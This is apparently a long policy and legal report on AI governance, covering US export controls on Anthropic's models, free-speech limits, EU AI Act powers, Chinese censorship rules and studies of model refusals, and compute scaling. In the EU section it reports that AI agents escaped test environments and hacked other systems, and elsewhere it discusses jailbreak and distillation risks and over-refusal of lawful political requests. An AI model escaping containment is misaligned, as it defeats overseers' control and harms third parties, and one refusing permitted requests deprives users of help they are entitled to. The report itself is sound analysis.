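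*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the order, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but distinguished between controlling the weights, dangerous answers, and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest case, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power has the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect foreign researchers at Anthropic, including some of those needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. It would not affect ordinary customers.

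The law is much harder to apply to access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable reveals neither its weights nor its source code, and that the bureau explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release.

The bureau had also told the cloud industry for years that remote use is not an export. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) opinion found that a company renting out computing capacity sends the customer no commodity, software or technology, and need not ask about the customer's nationality. BSA, a software trade group, quotes a 2011 opinion to the same effect. The comparison is imperfect because a customer who rents a computer brings the program and data, whereas Anthropic supplies the program that produces the answer. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer. It dealt with customers who used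 all the functions of an American program over the internet without downloading it, and found "no export of software". But the bureau added in the same sentence that "there may be export of technology in this context", and the government would need to rely on that possibility.

The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws just to settle a doubt.

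Critics also compare the model to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. According to the Harvard essay, if that possibility doesn't count as releasing the source code, the chance of extracting a model's abilities through its answers shouldn't count as releasing the model. This is a good argument about foreign nationals living in America. It is weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion covers only transfers inside the United States, and a company that sends object code overseas is still exporting it. For those users, Anthropic would have had to rely on the cloud opinions.

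The government's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract its models' abilities this way. This weakens the cloud comparison, because questioning a model at sufficient scale can transfer some of what makes it valuable, whereas renting a computer does not teach the customer how to build one. But the argument supports limits on suspicious bulk use far better than a ban on every foreign user, since one person's questions about a spreadsheet transfer almost nothing. Moreover, the risk that prompted the letter was a jailbreak, not distillation.

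Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead apply export law to a model's answers. That law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that explains how to build a controlled cyberweapon could meet that definition, and sending it to a foreigner would clearly be a release. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick put the licence requirement on the models and never said which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. Rozenshtein's argument is probably the firmest basis for a narrower order that covers dangerous answers rather than whole models. To justify a ban on all access this way, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, which the two sides disputed.

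Commerce had more orderly options. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that it could publish a temporary control, with technical thresholds that every developer could read, in a category that the regulations reserve for newly restricted items. The 2009 opinion also cites a separate rule that requires a company to get a licence for a service if it knows the service will directly assist certain missile or chemical and biological weapons work. That rule can apply even where nothing is exported, but because it requires knowledge, Commerce could not use it to switch off a model over what an unknown user might do.

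Sanctions law extends to some cloud services, such as those provided to Russia. But to protect the free exchange of information, Congress has barred the use of sanctions to control "informational materials". The Harvard essay says export-control law lacks this limit, but that is only partly right, because the secretary cannot use Section 4817 against technology covered by the same sanctions exceptions. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational material, Lutnick's first ground would probably fail, though the military-intelligence rule might survive.

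### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company that makes tools for trial lawyers, employed Canadian software developers who worked from Canada and had been using Fable. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also invoked the protection for informational materials.

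The court never decided any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Legion then voluntarily dropped the case, as *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July. Lutnick conceded nothing about the department's authority. The withdrawal followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to the wording quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, Legion's lawyer, as saying that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

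The next such order could easily go without a court ruling too. A developer that is losing customers every day has good reason to negotiate, and HSF Kramer's lawyers advise companies to consider whether cooperation would work faster than litigation. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies, so a company would have to show that officials acted outside their powers altogether or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

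### Would a release licence violate free speech?

Congress could fix most of these defects by passing a law that plainly covers access to AI models. The First Amendment's protection of free speech might still limit what that law could do.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that, to justify a ban, publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a district judge found such a danger and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

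Whether this law protects AI models depends partly on which part of the model is at issue. In the closest earlier case, *Bernstein v. Department of State*, the government required Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1996 a district court held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding. Other appeals courts have since accepted that code can be expressive, but have let the government regulate what the code does.

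Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, especially in academic work, but not the weights, which no human reads and which work more like object code. They also expect courts to protect a model's answers when a person uses the model to speak, but not to treat the model as a speaker with its own rights. Mark and Scher favour government approval of dangerous models, so their concessions on algorithms and answers are more credible than their conclusion on weights. They acknowledge a difficulty with that conclusion, which is that the weights exist to produce language, so a ban on using them also stops the language.

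Users may have the best free speech claim. The Supreme Court has held that Americans have a right to receive even foreign propaganda, and it based that right on the listener's interest rather than the speaker's. An American cut off from a model could make a similar argument without having to show that software has rights.

A licence requirement could still be lawful. Courts sometimes accept an administrative prior restraint, such as a permit system, if it has safeguards. Officials must follow clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A scheme that ignores the content of speech, such as a permit for large gatherings in a park, does not need all of these safeguards, but it still needs standards that limit officials' discretion.

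The June letter seems to fall short of those safeguards. It set no standard for getting a licence and no deadline for a decision, and its presumption of denial put the burden on Anthropic. Those faults would matter under the First Amendment only if a court agreed that the order restricted speech.

How strong a reason the government needs would also depend on what the safety tests require. A requirement to protect weights from thieves does not restrict what a model says, so the government would need only an important reason for it. A ban on explaining how to make a biological weapon restricts particular information, so a court could demand a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think such a ban could survive, and point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching terrorist organisations how to resolve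 conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that an attack was near. They are less sure that judges would accept the more speculative danger of humans losing control of AI as a justification.

They see a bigger obstacle in the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. A general licensing system built from existing export rules would be an obvious target for a legal challenge under that doctrine.

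### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has a statute written for AI models, the AI Act. It does not require general approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, but developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

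A European official would thus have an express power to take a model off the market, without having to argue about whether a prompt is an export. The official would have to follow the Act's procedures, and the company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The first big test of these powers may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked the companies how they test and contain their models.

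Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This would leave a large gap, since an agent can do damage during a test as well as after a launch, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test meets this description once the agent breaks into somebody else's computer. The companies could answer that an accidental escape is not a real-world test, because nobody meant to run one. They would also find it harder to claim the exemption for a model already on sale.

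### Settled, contested and absent powers

Commerce's power to control chip exports is well established, and it could probably stop a company from sending a frontier model's weights to Chinese military intelligence. The written law clearly gives the Commission power to restrict a model inside the EU, though that power is only four months old. The American claim to control access is much weaker, because treating a foreigner's use of a chatbot as an export conflicts with the bureau's own published opinions, and extending a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to the whole world conflicts with the rule's wording. A court might still defer to the government on national security, but Legion had the stronger argument under the published law.

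Neither of Lutnick's grounds gave the department power to stop an American company from serving American citizens. Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. The company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it can check nationality reliably, Americans might keep access under a future order. That would reduce the harm within the United States and might make such an order politically easier to issue.

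For now, the power is effective without a court's approval. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. A developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider how long it could withstand being offline while a judge decided whether Kessler was right.

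## Do governments decide what a model may say or refuse?

In China, the government sets rules on what a public AI service may say, checks services against those rules before launch, and can shut down those that break them. The US government has no comparable rules for models sold to the public. Instead, it has used its power as a customer. It told agencies not to buy models with an ideological slant, and later labeled Anthropic a security risk in a dispute over how the military could use the company's model, Claude.

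### China's rules for public services

China's basic regulation on generative AI is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone offering generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and civic virtues. It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also bans terrorist propaganda and ethnic hatred, which many democracies restrict too, but the political bans are much vaguer. A developer can't easily tell in advance whether an honest answer about a local protest counts as harming the nation's image, so it has good reason to be cautious.

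The Measures treat the provider as the producer of whatever its model writes. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can demand to know where the training data came from and how workers labelled it. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service and, for crimes, prosecution. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies block it.

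The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can develop a model, and a company can use one internally, without following them. A covered service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

For a public chatbot, filing works as release approval. Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records in *China's AI Landscape* and found that filing typically takes two to five months and that developers must finish a model before they submit it. OpenAI waited only 13 days in Washington. However, the registry lists families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, and developers rarely file again for an update. The CAC therefore approves a service once and then has to rely on inspections and the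 provider's own caution.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Another 955 applications, which call on a model already filed, had registered with local offices. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives earlier totals of 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later. These figures count services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They also exclude services that failed, and they don't show which services developers made blander in order to pass.

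According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), app stores must check that a service has complied with these rules before they list it, and the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly large ones or those that generate illegal content.

### How a chatbot passes the test

The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), turns these broad duties into a test. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight are listed under socialist core values, including subversion, harm to the national image and "false and harmful information". The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

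The provider builds three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly. Assessors draw samples from each bank and check the model's answers.

| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers are clean |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
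| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The last test matters most for political speech. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, national image and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 15 out of a sample of 300. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics. An answer that harms the national image would count against the model in the first test, so the exam governs what models say as well as what they refuse.

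The standard also covers training data. A developer must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must filter the rest. Providers also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly. Users who repeatedly enter forbidden material can lose access to the service.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply these rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the more demanding parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Several of those companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu, helped draft the standard.

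### What Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American models from the GPT and Llama families. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. Pan and Xu generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in both Chinese and English where a model allowed it.

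In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's only about 8%, which is within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Refusals are better evidence of censorship than errors like this, which are hard to distinguish from an ordinary lack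 of information, because models with little information about a subject often make things up.

Most of the models in that study date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in a foreign country, and 29% set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

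General caution can't explain that gap, because the requests were otherwise identical. The models also refused 60% of requests that would help bring people together, compared with 33% of those that only expressed a political view. Even among pro-government requests, they refused 54% of those for mobilisation and 24% of those expressing opinions. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found a similar pattern, with censors tolerating a good deal of criticism but cracking down on anything that might bring crowds onto the streets.

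When refusing requests, the models distinguish less finely between criticism and mobilisation than the human censors did. They refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled them non-mobilising 95% of the time. A company would behave in roughly this way if it faced punishment for letting something through but little for blocking too much.

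In Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests neither helped nor openly refused, compared with 2% in English. These answers sent the user to official channels or qualified the help so heavily that it was of little use. China's national standard sets a 5% limit on refusals, which gives developers a reason to prefer such answers, though nobody has shown that it caused the difference. Counting only open refusals therefore misses much of the censorship in Chinese.

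### Rules or training data?

Censorship could also affect a model without any rule about AI. Chinese censors have spent decades removing material from the web, so a model trained on what remains will give less information about the events they censored and more of the official version.

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in Nature, showed that governments influence what models say well beyond China. They searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up only 1.64% of the Chinese text, but as much as 24% of the documents mentioning political leaders or institutions. They then gave Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents,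 its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

They found signs of the same thing in commercial products. In about 75% of comparisons, human judges rated the answer given in Chinese as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the one given in English, without knowing which was which. Across 37 countries, models tended to answer more favourably about a government in its own language where the press was less free. A follow-up by Solomon Messing, one of the team, found that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases at higher rates than older ones. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found censorship bias in every model it covered.

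A government can thus influence models it does not regulate, even without planning to, by controlling much of what people write in its language. Fortune (2026) notes that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

Training data seems to explain favourable answers better than it explains refusals. Pan and Xu reasoned that if Chinese-language data were the main cause, the gap between Chinese and American models should shrink a lot when people ask in English, but it didn't. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models treated China differently from other countries, and that the difference was larger in English than in Chinese. One would expect the opposite if Chinese text alone were responsible.

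Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on which the two groups of models differed much less. Weaker technology or different commercial aims are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The result is little evidence against the training-data explanation, because censors remove sensitive material first, and a model trained on what remains would know least about those subjects. Pan and Xu also observed that ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the Measures took effect, refused far less than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and they don't claim that this evidence is conclusive.

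Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found signs that the sensitivity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Chinese political topics came from post-training, when a developer shapes the behavior of a model that has already learned from bulk text. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to models trained on its answers. This suggests that at least part of the censorship is in the model's weights, not only in a filter on the company's servers. People abroad who download such a model would also get the censorship, unless someone removes it with further training.

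The regulator's own account is the most direct evidence that the rules matter. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI. Its report, which Pan and Xu quote, credits the campaign with getting BaiChuan to drop questionable data sources and the company 360 to improve its blocking of politically sensitive content. According to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*, police who inspected AI companies in 2026 found that most operators had concentrated their security resources on reducing inappropriate answers, which the regulator checks, and had neglected other controls.

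The rules almost certainly cause some of the refusals, but no study has measured how many. Separating the effect of the rules from that of the training data may be impossible even in principle, because the standard requires developers to filter that data. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of the same requests set in another country, although Chinese law doesn't bind them. Their developers may have trained them to be careful about political organising where it could get the user imprisoned, or the models may have learned this caution from their data. In either case, part of the Chinese models' caution might have the same source.

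### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model should be truthful and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, according to a summary of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

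The order is not neutral about where bias comes from. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology that distorts AI, and Trump said at the time that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models. A later president could keep the order's two principles but cite an opposing ideology as the example.

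Even so, unlike the Chinese Measures, the order restricts only sales to the government. A company that ignores both principles can still sell its model to any private customer in America. The order states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

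A purchase condition can still affect the model that other customers use. A developer could make a separate version for the government, but if maintaining two versions is expensive, or if the developer worries about attracting political attention, it may simply change the model for everyone. The government would then influence the answers the public gets, even though no rule applied to the public. This is the main way the order could make the approval claim true of content in the United States.

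Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget suggests that the direct pressure is fairly light. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued on 11 December 2025, told agencies how to apply the order. They had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Companies seeking federal contracts must measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. But Hickok (2026) objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get only weak scrutiny. The guidance will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director intervenes, according to Digital Policy Alert.

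Self-evaluation lets companies decide which answers count as neutral, an advantage that Hickok's criticism might obscure. If officials wrote the test, they would make that decision, as Chinese regulators do. But when companies write their own tests, the results are hard to trust or compare.

### Did the order change any model?

There is very little public evidence that the American order changed what models say or refuse. To show an effect, someone would need to put the same questions to models from before and after July 2025, then rule out the many other things that developers change between versions. No such study seems to exist for the order, and even the much larger Chinese effect has been hard to attribute to the rules.

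Anthropic has reported that Claude scored 94% for "even-handedness" on the company's own evaluation of political bias, according to Fortune. The score is weak evidence about government pressure, because Anthropic chose the questions and the marking scheme, and it has commercial reasons to avoid alienating customers on either side of politics, whoever is president.

A refusal to discuss politics is poor evidence of government control too, because developers who are nervous about controversy can produce refusals that look like censorship. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 also refused politically sensitive prompts with negligible malicious intent. Meta released that model in 2024, a year before the order.

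The one documented change to an American model under government pressure, Fable 5's new classifier, concerned cyberattacks and had nothing to do with politics.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the case of Fable, officials worried that a model would help the wrong people. The Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over whether a model's maker could limit the government's own use of it. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to spy on or sabotage military systems.

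The government's position was close to the procurement terms proposed in 2026, which would require a company selling AI to the government to permit "any lawful use" of it. Like the order on woke AI, such a term applies only to companies that want the contract. The argument for it is that elected officials and the law should decide what the armed forces do, and that a general can't plan an operation if a supplier might object to how its AI is used. The argument against it is that the law may permit uses the supplier considers dangerous, particularly where legislators haven't caught up with the technology.

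Permission to use a model for a task also doesn't guarantee that the model will do it. A government could have a contract for any lawful use and still get refusals if the developer had trained the model to decline certain tasks. To avoid those refusals, the government would have to make the developer retrain the model or supply a version without them. That demand would fully count as a content requirement, even if it applied only to the military's copy.

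By designating Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon told everyone else who works with the military that the company's products were suspect. If the Pentagon had simply bought from a competitor, Anthropic would have lost only one customer.

In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one government designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, allowing the government to treat Anthropic as a security risk. The designations rest on different laws, so neither decision automatically cancels the other.

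On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling against the company still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had not given up its limits, and the dispute offers no example of a company changing its model because the Pentagon told it to.

The appeals court's reasoning could matter more than its result. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every company that runs a closed model has that ability. If the ability alone makes a supplier dangerous, the Pentagon could apply the label to any of them. A company could then protect itself only by staying on good terms with the department or by handing over a copy of its model that it can no longer change. But the company couldn't fix that copy if it later turned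 out to be unsafe.

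## How far does compute decide who has the most capable model?

Compute does more to determine which companies can compete for the lead than which of them has the most capable model. A laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute can get close to the frontier, but no laboratory with so little appears to have taken the lead since 2023. Among the few companies with plenty of compute, the one with the most doesn't reliably have the best model.

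### Why more compute gives better models

Before post-training, the developer pre-trains a language model by adjusting its weights until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. This takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a bigger model or using more text requires more compute. Bigger models can capture finer patterns, and more text contains more patterns.

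Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Lower is better.
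- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. They estimated it at 1.69.
- *A* and *B* set the size of the penalties for having a finite model and finite text. Their values were 406.4 and 410.7.
- *α* and *β* set how fast those penalties shrink as the model and the text grow. Their values were about 0.34 and 0.28.

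The last two terms make up the reducible error, which a developer can shrink by spending more. If the developer divides extra compute optimally between a bigger model and more text, the reducible error falls in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power *αβ*/(*α* + *β*). With the published exponents, that power is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30%, since 1/10^0.154 is about 0.70. Halving the error takes about 90 times the compute.

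These slow returns help explain why so few companies compete at the frontier. A company with slightly less compute than its rival is barely behind, but it would have to multiply its spending to gain a clear advantage.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fit was off, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. With their corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 34%. The correction matters more for how to spend a budget, because the original formula implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter and the corrected one implies about 20. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) showed that more flexible statistical methods fit the same data better than the formula does. One of them gave an overall exponent of 0.16, or a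 cut of about 31% for the same increase in compute. The estimate of roughly a third is therefore fairly robust for models like those of 2022, but less certain for models hundreds of times larger.

Prediction error, or loss, is also an imperfect measure of useful ability. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its loss at about 1.94, or about 1.86 with ten times the compute. Nobody could tell from those two numbers whether the better model can repair a broken program or plan a cyberattack. Some abilities improve a lot when loss falls slightly, while others barely improve, and post-training can make a model far more useful without much changing how well it predicts ordinary text.

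The law also does not imply that compute is all that counts. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used about four times as much text. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on a broad exam because this was a better way to divide the compute.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two advantages by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose one company has 100 units of compute, and a rival has 10 units but methods that are three times as efficient. The rival's effective compute is 10 × 3 = 30 units, less than a third of the first company's. By the 2022 formula, its reducible error would be about 20% higher. The rival would need methods ten times as efficient to match the first company's effective compute.

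A rival that is three times as efficient narrows a ten-to-one gap in compute only if the richer company doesn't adopt its methods. If the rival publishes them, both companies become three times as efficient and the gap returns to ten to one. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek*, distinguish between an "access effect", in which better methods let smaller developers reach a given capability, and a "performance effect", in which the same methods let developers with more chips build stronger models. An efficient open model can therefore give many more people capabilities once limited to the leading developers, without reducing those developers' lead.

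### The "secret sauce" study

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of compute from everything else. It estimates the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compares it with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It then divides the differences in scores among four factors.

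| Factor | What it covers | Share of differences between models | Contribution to frontier growth, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Training compute | 32% across all models, 45% among major developers | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | Better methods available across the field | 3% to 10% | +0.7 |
| Company effects, or "secret sauce" | A developer's lasting advantage in methods, data or engineering | 14% to 34% | +0.3 |
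| Model effects | Everything else, such as specialisation or a lucky experiment | 32% to 47% | −1.3 |

The ranges reflect different selections of models. The last column compares the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Log-odds measure test scores in a way that allows for the difficulty of improving an already high score. Across all 809 models, ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

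The headline result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, with exact shares of 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Adjusted for guessing, Llama 2 70B scored 30% and GPT-4.5 scored 85%, using nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. The extra compute accounts for more than all of the improvement because GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

Efficiency mattered far more below the frontier. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Differences between companies were larger still. Mertens and colleagues compared each major developer with a group of small ones and found that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the group and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. The largest advantage was 61-fold. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After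 allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period.

The company effect in these efficiency figures includes gains from "teacher models", so a developer that trains a small model on a large model's answers looks efficient partly because somebody else paid for the large one. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also nearly as large as the estimated effects, so the study is least informative about company-specific efficiency at the companies people worry about.

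The frontier result has its own weakness, because it relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI doesn't publish. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without models that needed such estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best model at the end of the period, and compute still appeared to explain most of the growth. But they put V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a figure some 16 times lower, about 4 × 10²⁴, for DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. The figures probably differ because Mertens and colleagues multiplied by all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although the model uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token.

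With Epoch's figure and the study's own slope, compute would explain a bit under a third of the improvement from Llama 2 to DeepSeek V3, rather than about four-fifths. This recalculation is rough and doesn't change the GPT-4.5 comparison, but it means the main check on the 80–90% figure supports it much less than it appears to.

### Growth over time and differences at one date

Even if the 80–90% figure is right, it would mostly explain why the best model of 2025 was better than the best model of 2023, rather than why one company's model is better than another's on the same day.

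A 5,000-fold increase in compute over two years outweighs every other factor. At any one time, leading rivals are much closer in compute, often within a factor of ten, which is less than the 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer. A company with several times less compute than a rival could plausibly produce the more capable model in a single release, through better methods or luck.

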